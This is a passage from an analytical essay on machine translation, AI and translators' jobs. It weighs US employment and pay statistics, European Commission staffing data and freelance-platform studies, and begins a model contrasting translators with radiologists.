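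Newer models make fewer mistakes of this kind. *AI agents may be worth the hype but not the resources (yet)* (Briva-Iglesias and Dogru, 2025) tested several systems on a 537-word contract and a short news text. Professional evaluators gave OpenAI's o1-preview, a model from 2024, 3.92 out of 4 for accuracy in Spanish and 3.94 in Catalan. Two texts are too few to show how often a system makes a serious legal mistake, but her example would be a weak defence of the profession today. The signature requirement is a stronger defence because it applies however good machine translation gets.

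Not all legal translation is safe, though. The translator who reported rate cuts of about 50% works partly on legal texts. A company that wants to read a contract for its own information doesn't need a signed translation, so an agency can send the contract for post-editing like any other document. The protection seems to depend more on how the client will use the translation than on its subject.

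Chechelnitsky and colleagues interviewed 19 translators in January and February 2026, including some who worked on legal, medical and literary texts. They described seven as "traditionals", who prefer dictionaries, pen and paper and their own knowledge of a field, and who deal more directly with clients. This group included both of the legal translators and three of the four literary ones. Such work still exists, but the researchers found participants through personal contacts and social media, so the interviews can't be used to estimate how much is left.

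Literary translators also do work that standard tests barely measure. One described researching an author's background and writing style before starting, to take account of them in the translation. Publishers who care about this have good reason to keep paying for it. But book translators probably made up much of the translator group in the Society of Authors survey, and more than a third of that group had already lost work by January 2024.

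## Reading the data on translators

Official American statistics show a much smaller change than translators report in surveys about lost work and lower rates. The number of interpreters and translators grew very quickly until about 2010, grew slowly for another decade and has fallen slightly since. But the figures count interpreters and translators together and are least reliable for freelancers, whom clients can drop most easily.

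### Headcount since 1999

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes two series that cover most of this period. OEWS counts only employees, while the Employment Projections programme also counts the self-employed. Handel used both in his study of occupations thought to be at risk. He found that the number of translators working as employees roughly tripled between 1999 and 2009, and that the number including the self-employed grew by 49.4% between 2008 and 2018, when the total number of jobs grew by 6.6%.

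The table's figures for other years come from editions of the Bureau's *Occupational Employment and Wages*, including those for 2002, May 2007, May 2011 and May 2023. The wider counts for 2016 and 2023 come from Slator, a news site for the language industry, and the one for 2024 comes from Singulariki, a site that republishes the Bureau's projections.

| Year | Employees only (OEWS) | Including the self-employed (Employment Projections) |
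|---|---|---|
| 1999 | 13,600 | |
| 2002 | 18,600 | |
| 2007 | 33,680 | |
| 2008 | | 50,900 |
| 2009 | 40,000 | |
| 2011 | 47,950 | |
| 2016 | | 68,200 |
| 2018 | | 76,100 |
| 2020 | 56,920 | |
| 2022 | 52,160 | |
| 2023 | 51,560 | 78,300 |
| 2024 | | 75,300 |
| 2025 | 52,060 | 73,900 |

The two columns aren't comparable. Even within the second column, each figure is the starting point of a separate forecast, so a small difference between years may only reflect a revision.

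The number of employees grew by about 11% a year between 1999 and 2009, but only about 2% a year between 2011 and 2020. Handel's 49.4% doesn't show this slowdown because his decade begins in 2008, when growth was still fast. Employers added about 8,000 interpreters and translators between 2009 and 2011.

The wider count has fallen by 4,400 since 2023, and the whole fall seems to have been among the self-employed. They made up 22% of the occupation in 2016 and 32% in 2023, according to Slator, and 28% in 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics. Those shares imply about 15,000 self-employed people in 2016, 25,000 in 2023 and 21,000 in 2025, with about 53,200 employees in all three years. One would expect AI to reduce the number of freelancers first, but the Bureau estimates that number from its small household survey, so part of both the rise and the fall could be chance.

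Among employees, nearly all of the decline came before ChatGPT. The Bureau estimated that there were 56,920 in May 2020 and 52,160 in May 2022, a fall of 8%, and the number has hardly changed since. The 2022 and 2025 estimates differ by only 100. Comparing them is a fairly clean test, because the 2022 data end six months before ChatGPT's release and the 2025 data begin in the month it came out. If the 2025 estimate has about the same sampling error as the 2022 one (3.1%), that error could hide a real fall of up to about 9%, but not a collapse.

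Household surveys don't show a collapse either. Data USA, which republishes Census Bureau data, puts the workforce at 81,854 in 2018 and 82,682 in 2024. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Unemployment levels and rates by detailed occupation, 2025 Annual Averages* gives an unemployment rate of 4.1% for interpreters and translators, slightly below the 4.3% for all workers. But in a typical month that rate depends on one or two people in the sample, and the same table has only 19,000 radiologists, about half the number in the medical records. The rate also doesn't capture translators who have given up and taken other jobs, such as shop work.

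### A smaller share of American jobs

The Financial Times reached a gloomier conclusion in 2026 from data on employees. It found that the share of American employment held by "translators", meaning the combined occupation, was almost 20% below its peak.

The number of interpreters and translators working as employees fell by only 8.5% between May 2020 and May 2025. If their share of all jobs peaked in 2020, more than half of its fall came from growth in other jobs. The pandemic probably exaggerated the peak too, because employers had just cut millions of other jobs.

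Still, the occupation used to grow many times faster than the rest of the workforce, so falling behind is a real change. If interpreters and translators had kept their peak share of the workforce, about 64,000 would have been employees in May 2025, or 12,000 more than there were. That gap measures how far the occupation has fallen behind, whatever the cause.

The newspaper dates the earlier slowdown to around 2010 and connects it with the spread of Google Translate. The date alone is weak evidence, because the American economy was then recovering from a deep recession and no occupation can triple every ten years for long. Comparisons between local areas are more convincing. VoxEU's *Lost in translation* (2025) makes such comparisons and links heavier use of the app to lower translator employment.

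The Financial Times also cites an Oxford Internet Institute index of online freelance work, in which new translation projects on the major online marketplaces fell by almost 50% in the two years after ChatGPT's launch. The official headcounts would not capture most of this fall.

### Whether translators earn less than average

According to the same analysis, typical pay for translators is now consistently below the whole-economy average for the first time. The Bureau's main page on the occupation gives a median well above the median for all workers. The two claims appear to conflict because they use different averages.

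| Annual pay of employees, May 2025 | Interpreters and translators | All occupations | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median | $60,170 | $50,980 | 18% higher |
| Mean | $66,360 | $69,770 | 5% lower |

Surgeons and chief executives raise mean pay across the economy. Few interpreters and translators earn that much, and only a tenth make more than $103,660. The typical interpreter or translator still earns more than the typical American employee, but that is a modest standard for a job that usually requires a degree.

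Median pay for interpreters and translators has declined relative to the median for all workers, from 25% above it in 2016 to 20% above it in 2024 and 18% above it in 2025. WageDex, a site that compares the Bureau's pay figures, calculates that the occupation's median pay rose by 16.1% between 2019 and 2025, compared with 24.5% for the typical occupation. If it had kept up, the median would be about $4,400 higher. This relative loss is moderate, and far smaller than the cuts in piece rates that some freelancers describe.

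The official pay figures would miss most of those cuts. They exclude the self-employed, and the Bureau generally calculates annual pay by multiplying an hourly wage by 2,080 hours, a full working year. A part-time translator on $30 an hour therefore appears to earn $62,400 a year, even if her employer has just halved her hours. Data USA gives average earnings of $47,046 for the occupation in 2024, about a third below the national average of $69,878. This figure probably differs from the Bureau's mean largely because Data USA includes the self-employed and part-time work is common.

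### What earlier forecasts expected

The Bureau's forecasts from before large language models became widespread give a rough idea of the employment it expected without them. In 2016 the occupation had 68,200 jobs, and the Bureau projected 80,300 for 2026. If the occupation had added the same number of jobs each year, it would have had about 79,100 in 2025. It had 73,900, or 7% fewer.

In 2023 the occupation had 78,300 jobs, more than the 76,700 on the forecast's straight line. The whole shortfall appeared in the next two years. That timing fits an effect of large language models, and so does the pattern of losses, which seem to be among freelancers.

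The comparison with a later forecast, from 2019, looks worse. The Bureau projected that the number of jobs would rise from 77,400 to 92,900 by 2029, which implies about 86,700 in 2025, nearly 13,000 more than the actual number. But about 5,300 of that shortfall had already appeared by 2023, and the Bureau made this forecast just before the pandemic.

The Bureau has a poor record of forecasting this occupation. For 2008–18 it projected growth of 22.2%, less than half the actual growth, and its forecast for 2018 was 13,900 jobs too low. The shortfall of 5,200 jobs is a much smaller error, although this time the projection was too high.

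| Forecast period | Interpreters and translators | All occupations |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–18 | 22% | 10% |
| 2016–26 | 18% | 7% |
| 2019–29 | 20% | 4% |
| 2023–33 | 2% | 4% |
| 2025–35 | 2% | 3% |

In June 2024, Michigan Public (2024) reported that translator jobs were expected to grow by about 4% over the next decade, slightly faster than all jobs, and used this to argue that AI had not made translators redundant. The growth forecast dropped to 2% the following year. The latest forecast is for 75,400 jobs in 2035, fewer than in 2018, and expected annual openings have fallen from 7,500 to 6,000 in two editions of the forecast.

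The drop in forecast growth from 20% to 2% is unlikely to be the Bureau's judgment about AI, because the Bureau adjusts for new technology slowly and starts each forecast from recent employment, which had stopped growing. The Bureau does say that AI is making translators more efficient, but it gives the same reasons for growth as before, including a more diverse population and the military's need for linguists.

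### Interpreters in the same figures

The combined count of translators and interpreters could stay the same even if the number of translators fell sharply. Suppose half of the 52,000 employees are translators. If their number fell by a fifth while the number of interpreters rose by a fifth, the total wouldn't change. The Bureau expects sign-language interpreting to grow, and hospitals, courts and schools also need interpreters who can respond to people on the spot.

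The available breakdown by employer doesn't support this explanation, though. Between 2023 and 2025, professional, scientific and technical services, which include translation agencies, gained about 1,800 jobs, and their share of the total rose from 26% to 30%. Education lost about 3,000 jobs, and its share fell from 18% to 15%. Schools mostly need interpreters, for deaf pupils and for parents who don't speak English, so a boom in interpreting and a slump in translation would produce roughly the opposite pattern. Hospitals did gain about 500 jobs.

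The breakdown can't show whether growth in interpreting is masking a collapse in translation, because agencies supply interpreters as well as translations. If a school replaces its own interpreter with one from an agency, a job moves from one group to the other without any change in the work. People who say that such a collapse is being masked are guessing, at least about employees.

Few other countries' statistics would help, because the international classification of occupations also puts translators and interpreters in one group. Australia gives them separate codes, but its detailed counts come from the census, and the latest published results are from 2021.

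### The pandemic and offshoring

The pandemic is the most obvious alternative to AI as an explanation for the fall in employees between 2020 and 2022. Courts postponed hearings, schools closed and organisers cancelled conferences, which would have hurt interpreters more than translators. The pandemic explains the lack of a recovery less well, because total employment passed its pre-pandemic level long ago. One possible reason for the lack of a recovery is that interpreters now do more of their work by video. An interpreter who no longer drives between hospitals can take more appointments in a day, so employers could need fewer interpreters even without AI.

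Offshoring could also reduce American employment without reducing the total amount of translation, since a Spanish translator in Argentina may charge much less than one in Chicago. There is a precedent in computer programming. Handel found a steep fall in the number of American programmers, which the Bureau's researchers blamed mainly on offshoring.

AI and offshoring would both hit written translation hardest, so American figures alone can't separate their effects. But offshoring should give translators in cheaper countries more work, while AI should give them less. Online marketplaces are one of the main places where those translators find foreign clients, and new projects there have halved. This suggests that offshoring isn't the main cause of freelancers' recent losses, but it doesn't rule out offshoring as a partial cause, because agencies also send work abroad directly.

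### The International Monetary Fund and the European Commission

Some large employers have released their own figures. Kristalina Georgieva, head of the International Monetary Fund, said in January 2026 that the Fund had gone from 200 translators and interpreters to 50. That 75% cut is far larger than any decline in national statistics. But her figures combine the two occupations, and the Fund may have replaced some permanent staff with outside contractors.

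The European Commission's translation service is more informative because it reports its staff and output every year and doesn't include the Commission's interpreters, who work for a separate department. Politico Europe (2023) reported that the service had shrunk by 17% over a decade as it used more machine translation, and concluded that machines had replaced hundreds of translators. *Who killed the EU's translators?*, a discussion of that report on the translators' website ProZ.com, gives the staff as about 2,450 in 2013 and 2,000 in 2023. The service has kept shrinking since. The Commission's *Translating for Europe* (2025) lists 1,944 staff in 2024, and its *Key figures for 2025* (2026) lists 1,895 in 2025.

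The service's staff shrank while its workload grew. It translated 1.76 million pages in 2012, according to TermCoord's *Translation in the European Union* (2013), and 2.5 million in 2025, a rise of 42%. The European Commission reports that outside contractors translated 36% of the 2025 pages, which leaves about 844 in-house pages for each member of staff. Even if staff had translated every page in 2012, they would have averaged only about 720 each. Output per person has therefore risen by at least 17%, and by more if contractors did some of the work in 2012.

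Machine translation probably explains much of that gain, but the staff also shrank for budget reasons. In 2013 the EU institutions agreed to cut their posts by 5% over five years. A 5% cut to the translation service would have removed about 120 people, more than a quarter of those it had lost by 2023.

Outsourcing explains more of the latest change. Between 2024 and 2025, staff numbers and in-house pages both fell by about 2.5%, so output per person stayed the same. Excluding managers and support staff, it rose by about 3%. Contractors' pages rose by 28%, from about 700,000 to 900,000. Some of the Commission's in-house work evidently went to outside translators, who may well have post-edited machine drafts for less money.

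The Commission's machine translation system, eTranslation, processed 890 million pages in 2025, more than 350 times as many as the translation service. Few people would have paid a translator for most of these pages, so the total is a poor measure of lost work. Use of the system nearly quadrupled between 2023 and 2024, but the service's staff shrank by only about 3% that year, not much faster than the average of 2% a year over the previous decade.

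The evidence from smaller EU bodies is mixed. Paperjam reports that managers at the EU's Translation Centre in Luxembourg, which serves EU agencies, haven't replaced people who left, and that some agencies have turned to cheaper freelancers or their own tools. In an internal survey in early 2025, more than three-quarters of the Centre's translators said their workload was rarely or never sustainable. But Slator's *DG TRAD and EU Translation Centre Are Hiring* describes both the Centre and the European Parliament's translation service as growing. The Parliament's vacancies are for proofreaders and language editors in 12 languages, some on temporary contracts, so they aren't evidence that it needs more translators.

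## Estimating how many translation jobs are missing

The number of American interpreting and translation jobs grew rapidly before 2018, but it might have grown even faster without machine translation. To estimate how many jobs are missing, researchers compare translators whom machine translation affected strongly with people or places it affected less, and assume that both groups would have followed the same trend without it.

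### Cities that used Google Translate more

Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as an app. According to Coconote's summary of their work, *AI Impact on Translation Jobs* (2025), they combined employment figures from the Census Bureau's American Community Survey with data on Google searches, job advertisements and wages. Comparing areas controls for anything that affected the whole country equally, such as the recovery from the recession.

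A regression of this kind fits a straight line to the 695 areas:

*growth in translator jobs = a + b × growth in Google Translate use + other local factors + error*

The slope, b, is the change in job growth for each extra percentage point of growth in use of the app. It was about −0.7, so where use rose by one point more, employment of interpreters and translators grew by 0.7 points less. If employment grew by 30% in one city, the line predicts growth of 23% in a city where use rose by 10 points more.

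A slope like this doesn't prove that the app caused the difference. If a city's main translation agency closed, people might turn to Google Translate because they had nobody to hire, and the loss of jobs would have caused the rise in use. Llanos-Paredes and Frey therefore also used an instrumental variable, a factor that changes how much people use the app but affects translators' jobs only through that use.

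Suppose some cities happened to get fast mobile internet earlier than others. If use of the app rose by 5 points more in those cities and translator employment grew by 3.5 points less, dividing −3.5 by 5 gives an effect of −0.7 points of employment growth per point of app use. The closure of an agency can't distort this result, because it had nothing to do with which cities got fast internet first. But early mobile internet might also have helped local clients find cheap translators abroad, and the estimate would then wrongly count jobs lost to offshoring as part of the app's effect. Statistical tests can't fully rule out that early internet affected employment in some way other than through the app.

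Llanos-Paredes and Frey also ran placebo regressions, which look for an effect where none should exist. For example, a researcher might check whether use of the app after 2010 is associated with translator employment before 2010, or with the number of plumbers. If it were, something other than the app would probably explain the main result too. They report that the instrumental variable and the placebo tests both support their finding.

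Another weakness of comparing cities is that translators don't need to live near their clients. If a company in Denver replaces a Chicago freelancer with Google Translate, the rise in use appears in Denver and the lost work in Chicago, so the regression doesn't link the two and understates the loss. The regression would overstate the national loss if agencies moved jobs from high-use cities to low-use ones.

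The local employment figures are also imprecise. The survey's national estimate of about 82,000 interpreters and translators averages fewer than 120 per area, and the survey covers only about 1% of Americans each year. An average area would therefore have about one interpreter or translator in a year's sample. Random errors in these figures wouldn't bias the slope but would make it less certain.

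### The estimate of 28,000 jobs

Frey estimates that about 28,000 more jobs would have appeared between 2010 and 2023 without machine translation. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 78,300 interpreters and translators in 2023, so there would have been about 106,300. The missing jobs are 26% of that total. Using the Census survey's count of about 82,000 instead gives almost the same share.

If the estimate is right, machine translation had disrupted the occupation before large language models became popular. The loss averages about 2,150 jobs a year, which growth in the rest of the occupation could easily hide.

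This estimate implies that the occupation would have grown by about 5% a year, from 50,900 jobs in 2008 to 106,300 in 2023, instead of the actual 2.9%. That is plausible, because the number of employees had grown by about 11% a year in the decade to 2009. But the occupation had more jobs in 2018 than the Bureau had forecast in 2008, so measured against that forecast, no jobs were missing. The number of missing jobs therefore depends heavily on the assumed growth rate.

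The regression also can't directly measure how much translator employment would have grown nationally without machine translation, because it only compares areas with more and less use. A national total requires assuming that the same slope would apply if use fell to zero everywhere. The slope would not capture an effect shared by all areas, such as a fall in prices on a national market. The figure of 28,000 is therefore much less certain than the finding that translator employment grew more slowly where people used the app more.

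Machine translation also affected demand for language skills in other jobs. Frey reports that the number of job advertisements asking for Spanish, Chinese, German, French or Japanese grew much less in areas where people used machine translation heavily than in other areas. The effect was smaller in information technology and engineering, perhaps because those jobs need people who can discuss technical problems with foreign colleagues. A company may drop a language requirement for a sales job without cutting the job, so these results show lower demand for a skill and can't be added to the 28,000.

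Frey also says that the American translation industry's revenue grew from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021. This growth of about 10% was slower than inflation, so it doesn't indicate booming demand. The figures may not be for the United States, because $37 billion would be more than $450,000 for every interpreter and translator in the country.

### Whether searches show what companies do

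Gabriel Fairman, who founded the translation software company wxrks, objects that public searches for Google Translate are weak evidence about the companies that buy most translation. He argues that these companies use long-term contracts and specialist vendors, while ordinary people use the app to read web pages, as Gomes reports in *Is Google Translate Replacing Translators?*, an article on the wxrks website.

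He is probably right that searches are a crude measure. A tourist who searches for "Google Translate" to read a menu would not have hired a translator. A regular user of the app may not search for it, and an agency may use other software. But if searches were pure noise, they would not predict which cities had slower growth in translator employment. Random errors in measuring use usually pull the slope towards zero, so they would make the estimated loss too small.

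The objection would be stronger if searches were high in places where translators were losing work for another reason. People in cities with many new immigrants might search more, but those cities should also need more interpreters, which would make the estimated job loss smaller. A better test would use records of machine translation purchases by companies in each city.

Fairman also argues that agencies rarely advertise jobs because they already have networks of freelancers. This is a good reason to distrust job advertisements for counting translators, but the main result uses employment data from the Census survey, which includes freelancers. His last objection is that American jobs may have moved to countries such as Brazil or Vietnam. If jobs left all American cities at the same rate, the comparison between cities would already account for the loss. Offshoring could explain the result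 only if it was greater in cities with more searches, and even then machine translation might have made the offshoring easier.

### When Google switched to neural translation

Google's move to neural translation in 2016 and 2017 allows a comparison between languages instead of cities. In *AI-Driven Labor Substitution*, Yilmaz, Naumovska and Aggarwal studied translation sales on a large online labour market before and after the switch. They found that the switch reduced the number of sales, both across the market and for individual translators. *Does AI Replace Labor (yet)?*, a seminar abstract that seems to describe an earlier version of the same study, says sales dropped considerably in the languages the neural system covered.

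This design avoids the problem of where clients and translators live. Its weakest assumption is that sales in all languages would have changed at the same rate without the new system. Google started with widely used languages, which might have been losing work on the platform anyway, perhaps because more cheap translators had joined.

But sales fell more for analytical texts than for cultural or emotional ones. If the supply of cheap Spanish translators had caused the fall, it should have affected a Spanish poem and a Spanish product manual about equally. One would expect this difference if clients were choosing machine translation for texts it handled well. Yilmaz and colleagues found a similar pattern in questions and answers on Stack Exchange after ChatGPT's release, though that is weaker evidence about translators because people don't pay for answers there.

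### Matched freelancers after ChatGPT

*AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) used the release of ChatGPT in the same way. It compared the work histories of translators and construction designers on a freelancing platform with clients and workers in more than 180 countries. Earlier research had rated construction design as one of the occupations least exposed to ChatGPT.

Their method, difference-in-differences, subtracts the change in an unaffected group from the change in an affected one. Suppose translators' average monthly earnings fell from $200 to $150, while designers' rose from $200 to $210. Translators lost $50 and designers gained $10, so the estimated effect of ChatGPT is a loss of $60. The designers' gain stands in for what translators would have gained without ChatGPT.

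To make the groups more alike, Qiao and colleagues paired each translator with a designer who had similar experience, prices, ratings and numbers of past jobs. This left 2,276 workers, about half of them translators. The researchers compared May to October 2022 with January to October 2023, leaving out the two months around the release. After the release, translators took 9.0% fewer translation jobs a month and earned 29.7% less from them, relative to the change among designers.

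Qiao and colleagues also estimated the counterfactual in two other ways, and both gave smaller losses. The estimated fall in earnings was 24% when they allowed each occupation its own trend over time, and about 15% when they replaced the matched designers with a weighted mix chosen to follow translators' earlier record more closely.

The method requires translators and designers to have followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release. The monthly estimates show no statistically significant gap before the release, but they are noisy. Translators' relative earnings ranged from 14% below to 28% above their October 2022 level, so a modest difference in trend could have gone undetected.

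The comparison group is the study's biggest weakness. Qiao and colleagues also compared construction designers with freelancers in 12 other occupations, and ten of these appeared to gain from ChatGPT. Photographers' earnings appeared to rise by 177%, a rise that can't be due to ChatGPT helping them take pictures. More likely, construction designers' earnings fell for some other reason, which made almost every other group look better by comparison. If so, translators' 29.7% loss was measured against a group whose earnings were also falling, and their true loss could be greater.

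### How large the fall in earnings was

The percentages also depend on how the researchers treated months without translation work. In about four-fifths of the translators' monthly records, the person took no translation job and so earned nothing from it. Qiao and colleagues measured earnings in logarithms, which turn equal percentage changes into equal steps. Zero has no logarithm, so they presumably added $1 to every figure first.

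On that scale, going from one typical job of about $276 in a month to none is a drop of roughly 5.6 units. The average share of translators' jobs that were translation jobs, counting a month without work as zero, fell by 5.7 percentage points. If this means about six more months in every hundred without a translation job, those months would account for a fall of about 0.32 units (0.057 × 5.6). The reported fall of 29.7% corresponds to 0.353 units, so nearly all of it could come from months with no translation work.

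The exact percentage therefore depends partly on the unit of currency. If the researchers had measured earnings in cents, the same loss of work would have counted as about 0.58 units, which converts to a fall of about 44%. The 9.0% figure for jobs may instead understate the fall, because the same calculation can make a large percentage fall look small when most months have no jobs or one.

The number of months with work is easier to interpret. Across the full sample, translators had translation work in about 19 months out of every hundred, so losing six of those would be a fall of nearly a third. The matched translators probably worked more often, because the matching required a record of prices and ratings, so their percentage loss was probably smaller. The study is good evidence that translators lost work, but 29.7% is not a precise estimate of lost income.

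The loss was also larger for translators who had taken more jobs than the median before ChatGPT. They lost about 14% of their jobs on the study's measure, and the others lost 4%. Qiao and colleagues suggest that experience no longer gave translators much advantage, or that experienced translators expected conditions to worsen and began to leave. Another possible reason is that translators who rarely had work had few jobs to lose. Translators in the United States lost about as much as those elsewhere.

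Freelancers in a category that combined language tutoring and interpreting took about 7% fewer jobs, and their earnings fell by an amount small enough that it could be due to chance. This is some evidence that ChatGPT affected interpreters less than translators, although the category also includes tutors.

### When better AI stops helping workers

Web developers on the same platform took 6.4% more jobs after ChatGPT's release. To explain why the same software helped them and hurt translators, Qiao and colleagues built a model in which every occupation has an inflection point. Each improvement in AI helps workers until AI reaches that point and harms them afterward.

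The model assumes that *n* identical freelancers compete, each choosing how many jobs to do. AI can complete a share *a* of the tasks in a job, so a job that used to cost a freelancer *c* in time and effort now costs (1 − *a*)*c*. But as AI improves, more clients do the work themselves. The price is *S*(*a*) − *bQ*, where *Q* is the total number of jobs sold, *b* is how much each extra job lowers the price, and *S*(*a*) is the most that any client would pay, which falls as *a* rises. Each freelancer then does this many jobs:

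*q* = [*S*(*a*) − (1 − *a*)*c*] / [*b*(*n* + 1)]

A small improvement in AI saves the freelancer *c* per unit of *a* and lowers what clients will pay by the slope of *S*. Freelancers gain as long as the saving is larger than the drop in what clients will pay, and the inflection point comes when the two are equal. The table gives an invented example with nine freelancers, *c* = 40, *b* = 1 and *S*(*a*) = 100 − 60*a*².

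| Share of tasks AI can do | Cost of a job | Price of a job | Jobs per freelancer | Profit per freelancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40.0 | 46.0 | 6.0 | 36 |
| One third | 26.7 | 33.3 | 6.7 | 44 |
| Two thirds | 13.3 | 19.3 | 6.0 | 36 |
| All | 0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 16 |

The inflection point here is at one third. When AI can do two thirds of the tasks, freelancers are no worse off than they were without it, but further improvement makes them poorer. Prices fall from the start, even while freelancers are gaining, so a lower rate per word doesn't prove that translators have passed the inflection point.

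The model has only one inflection point because Qiao and colleagues assume that clients leave faster and faster as AI improves. This is plausible if clients recommend the software to each other, but clients who want a rough translation might instead leave first, while courts and hospitals keep paying human translators. Demand would then fall quickly at first and more slowly later, and the remaining translators could eventually gain from better software. Qiao and colleagues also hold the number of freelancers fixed, but easier work might attract newcomers who take a share of the gains.

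Qiao and colleagues used the release of GPT-4 in March 2023 to test the idea. According to the model, an occupation that GPT-3.5 had harmed should not benefit from a better version, and none of the 13 occupations was harmed by GPT-3.5 and then helped by GPT-4. But GPT-3.5 had harmed only three of them, so only those three could have contradicted the model. If each had been equally likely to go up or down after GPT-4, there would still have been a one in eight chance that none went up. The test also measured GPT-3.5's effect using only about ten weeks of data, from the start of 2023 to GPT-4's release.

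The model explains how an occupation can benefit from AI for years and then suffer from it, but it can't predict when that shift will happen. Qiao and colleagues acknowledge that it doesn't make quantitative predictions.

### Other evidence from freelance websites

Other researchers using freelance platforms also found that work declined after ChatGPT's release. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *"Generate" the Future of Work through AI*, found that job posts in the parts of the market most exposed to ChatGPT fell by 22.1% relative to less exposed parts, while bids from freelancers fell by only 16.8%. Clients found an alternative faster than freelancers moved to other work, so those who stayed faced more competition, with roughly 7% more bids for each remaining job.

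A larger study, by Ole Teutloff and colleagues, covers more than three million posts from January 2021 to September 2023. The Oxford Internet Institute's *The Winners and Losers of Generative AI in the Freelance Job Market* (2025) reports that demand for skills ChatGPT could partly replace, such as writing and translation, fell by 20% to 50% relative to unaffected skills. As in Qiao and colleagues' study, the largest falls were in work for experienced freelancers. *AI and jobs* (2025), a research review by del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues, gives the same range, but del Rio-Chanona and Teutloff worked on both the study and the review, so the review isn't independent confirmation.

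The Financial Times reports the steepest fall, almost 50% in new translation projects in the two years after ChatGPT's release, based on the Online Labour Index. This is a raw change with no comparison group, so it includes the effect of any other reason clients had for posting fewer projects. Online Labour Observatory's *Decoding the Online Labour Index (2016–2024)* says the index relied on data scraped from websites and stopped in September 2024, about two months before the end of that period. It describes the project counts as reasonably comparable from 2021 onwards.

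An earlier analysis of the same index shows a much smaller fall. In the Online Labour Observatory's *Has ChatGPT affected online labour demand?*, demand for writing and translation together was only about 10% below its average before ChatGPT. If translation made up a fifth of that category, halving it would account for the whole 10%. Demand for writing would then not have fallen, which would contradict the other studies, so the two figures probably cover different periods. An average over the months since ChatGPT's release would also show a smaller fall than the latest month alone if demand was still falling.

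The newest evidence is less dramatic. In *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age*, Chin, Kala and colleagues (2026) compared what people do with ChatGPT with what clients request on the freelance platform Upwork. The researchers work for OpenAI and Upwork, which both have an interest in the findings. They tracked how each of 63 categories of work changed as a share of posts between early 2023 and late 2025. In 43 categories, the change was consistent with ChatGPT simply replacing freelancers, with the share falling where people used ChatGPT relatively heavily and rising where they didn't. The other 20 didn't follow this pattern, so heavy use of ChatGPT for a type of work doesn't always mean fewer posts for freelancers.

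Translation isn't among the 15 categories that lost the most share between the first half of 2025 and the first half of 2026. The smallest loss on that list was 0.09 percentage points, so translation's share fell by no more than about that much. If translation made up 1% of posts, its share shrank by at most about a tenth that year. The decline may have been steepest earlier, but translation posts could also have fallen in step with the total, leaving their share unchanged.

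### Whether employees face the same losses

Employees are harder to drop than freelancers, and their work is usually more varied. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?* points out that an employee's job tends to combine many tasks, including meetings and managing other people, so software that does one task well may not eliminate the job. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) reports that in Teutloff and colleagues' data, demand fell most for short-term jobs, which are the least like permanent employment.

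Vacancy data also suggest that employees were safer during the first years of neural translation. *Not lost in translation* (Borgonovi, Hervé and Seitz, 2023), a study for the OECD, used online job advertisements for language professionals in ten countries from 2015 to 2019. *How AI Affected Translation and Language Professionals* (Marques, 2023) describes little overall change in postings for translators, with growth in the United States and Canada in 2018 and 2019 and a fall in Britain in 2016 and 2017. *AI is a Partner for Language Translators, Not a Replacement* (2023), by Lightcast, which supplied the data, concludes that translators use AI to get more done and aren't losing their jobs to it.

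That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The OECD researchers had no comparison group, so postings that held steady might otherwise have grown, just as a rising headcount might otherwise have risen faster. Yilmaz and colleagues found fewer freelance sales in the same years. Both results could be correct if companies kept their staff translators and sent fewer texts to freelancers. The advertisement data also end three years before ChatGPT's release.

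More recent research on employees hasn't found large losses, but most of it covers many occupations at once. del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report effects smaller than 1% in Denmark. Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) found in *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* that AI replaced a lot of work within particular tasks but had a modest effect on total employment, partly because firms that adopted it grew. Losses were also smaller when AI affected only a few of an occupation's tasks, because workers could spend more time on the others.

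That is bad news for translators, because for many of them translating is nearly the whole job. A staff translator who also manages projects, maintains lists of approved terms and advises colleagues has much more other work to move into than a freelancer who only translates files. How far the platform results apply to employees therefore depends on which tasks the employees do, which official statistics don't record.

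The number of interpreters and translators on American employers' payrolls has held steady since 2022. This rules out a fall like the one on freelance websites for the two groups combined, but not for translators alone. If half of these employees are translators, a 15% cut in translators' jobs, matching Qiao and colleagues' lowest estimate of the fall in freelance earnings, would lower the combined count by only 7.5%, which sampling error could hide. Employers may still be waiting for staff to retire, or giving them machine drafts to correct instead of hiring more people, and neither would have changed the headcount much by 2025.

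## Explaining why the two occupations diverged

American employers are still competing for radiologists, while freelance translators have lost orders and agencies have cut the rates they pay them. Whether the customer can use AI without the professional seems to matter more than the common explanation, which is that reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, whereas translating is nearly all of a translator's. This conclusion rests on a simple model of how much the common explanation could matter and on the evidence about the model's inputs.

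### A simple model of employment

Suppose AI makes a share *s* of a worker's time *k* times as productive. The labour that each scan or translation needs, as a fraction of what it needed before, is then

*L* = 1 − *s* + *s*/*k*

If the volume of work changes by a factor of *V* and everyone keeps the same hours, employment changes by a factor of *V* × *L*.

For radiologists, a 2012 time study puts *s* at 0.364. If AI doubled reading speed, a department that spent 364 of every 1,000 hours on reading would need only 182. Its total would fall to 818 hours, so *L* is 0.82. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports that caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025. Since 1.25 × 0.818 is 1.02, employment would be about 2% higher despite the faster reading.

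There is no comparable figure for translators, so 0.9 is only an illustration. With the same doubling of speed, *L* is 0.1 + 0.45, or 0.55. A 25% rise in volume would leave employment 31% lower, and volume would have to grow by 82% to keep employment unchanged.

Some of the growth in volume could come from AI itself, because people buy more of a service when it gets cheaper. Suppose the price falls by the same percentage as the labour needed per unit. If the elasticity of demand is *e*, a 1% fall in both raises volume by about *e*%, so employment changes by about (*e* − 1)% and falls only if *e* is below 1. For larger changes, if elasticity stays constant and labour per unit falls to a fraction *L* of its original level, employment becomes *L* to the power 1 − *e* times its original level.

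| Demand elasticity | Radiologists (*L* = 0.82) | Translators (*L* = 0.55) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10% fewer jobs | 26% fewer jobs |
| 1 | No change | No change |
| 1.5 | 11% more jobs | 35% more jobs |

A large saving in labour doesn't necessarily hurt workers. If demand were elastic enough, translators would gain more jobs than radiologists, because the price of their service would fall much further.

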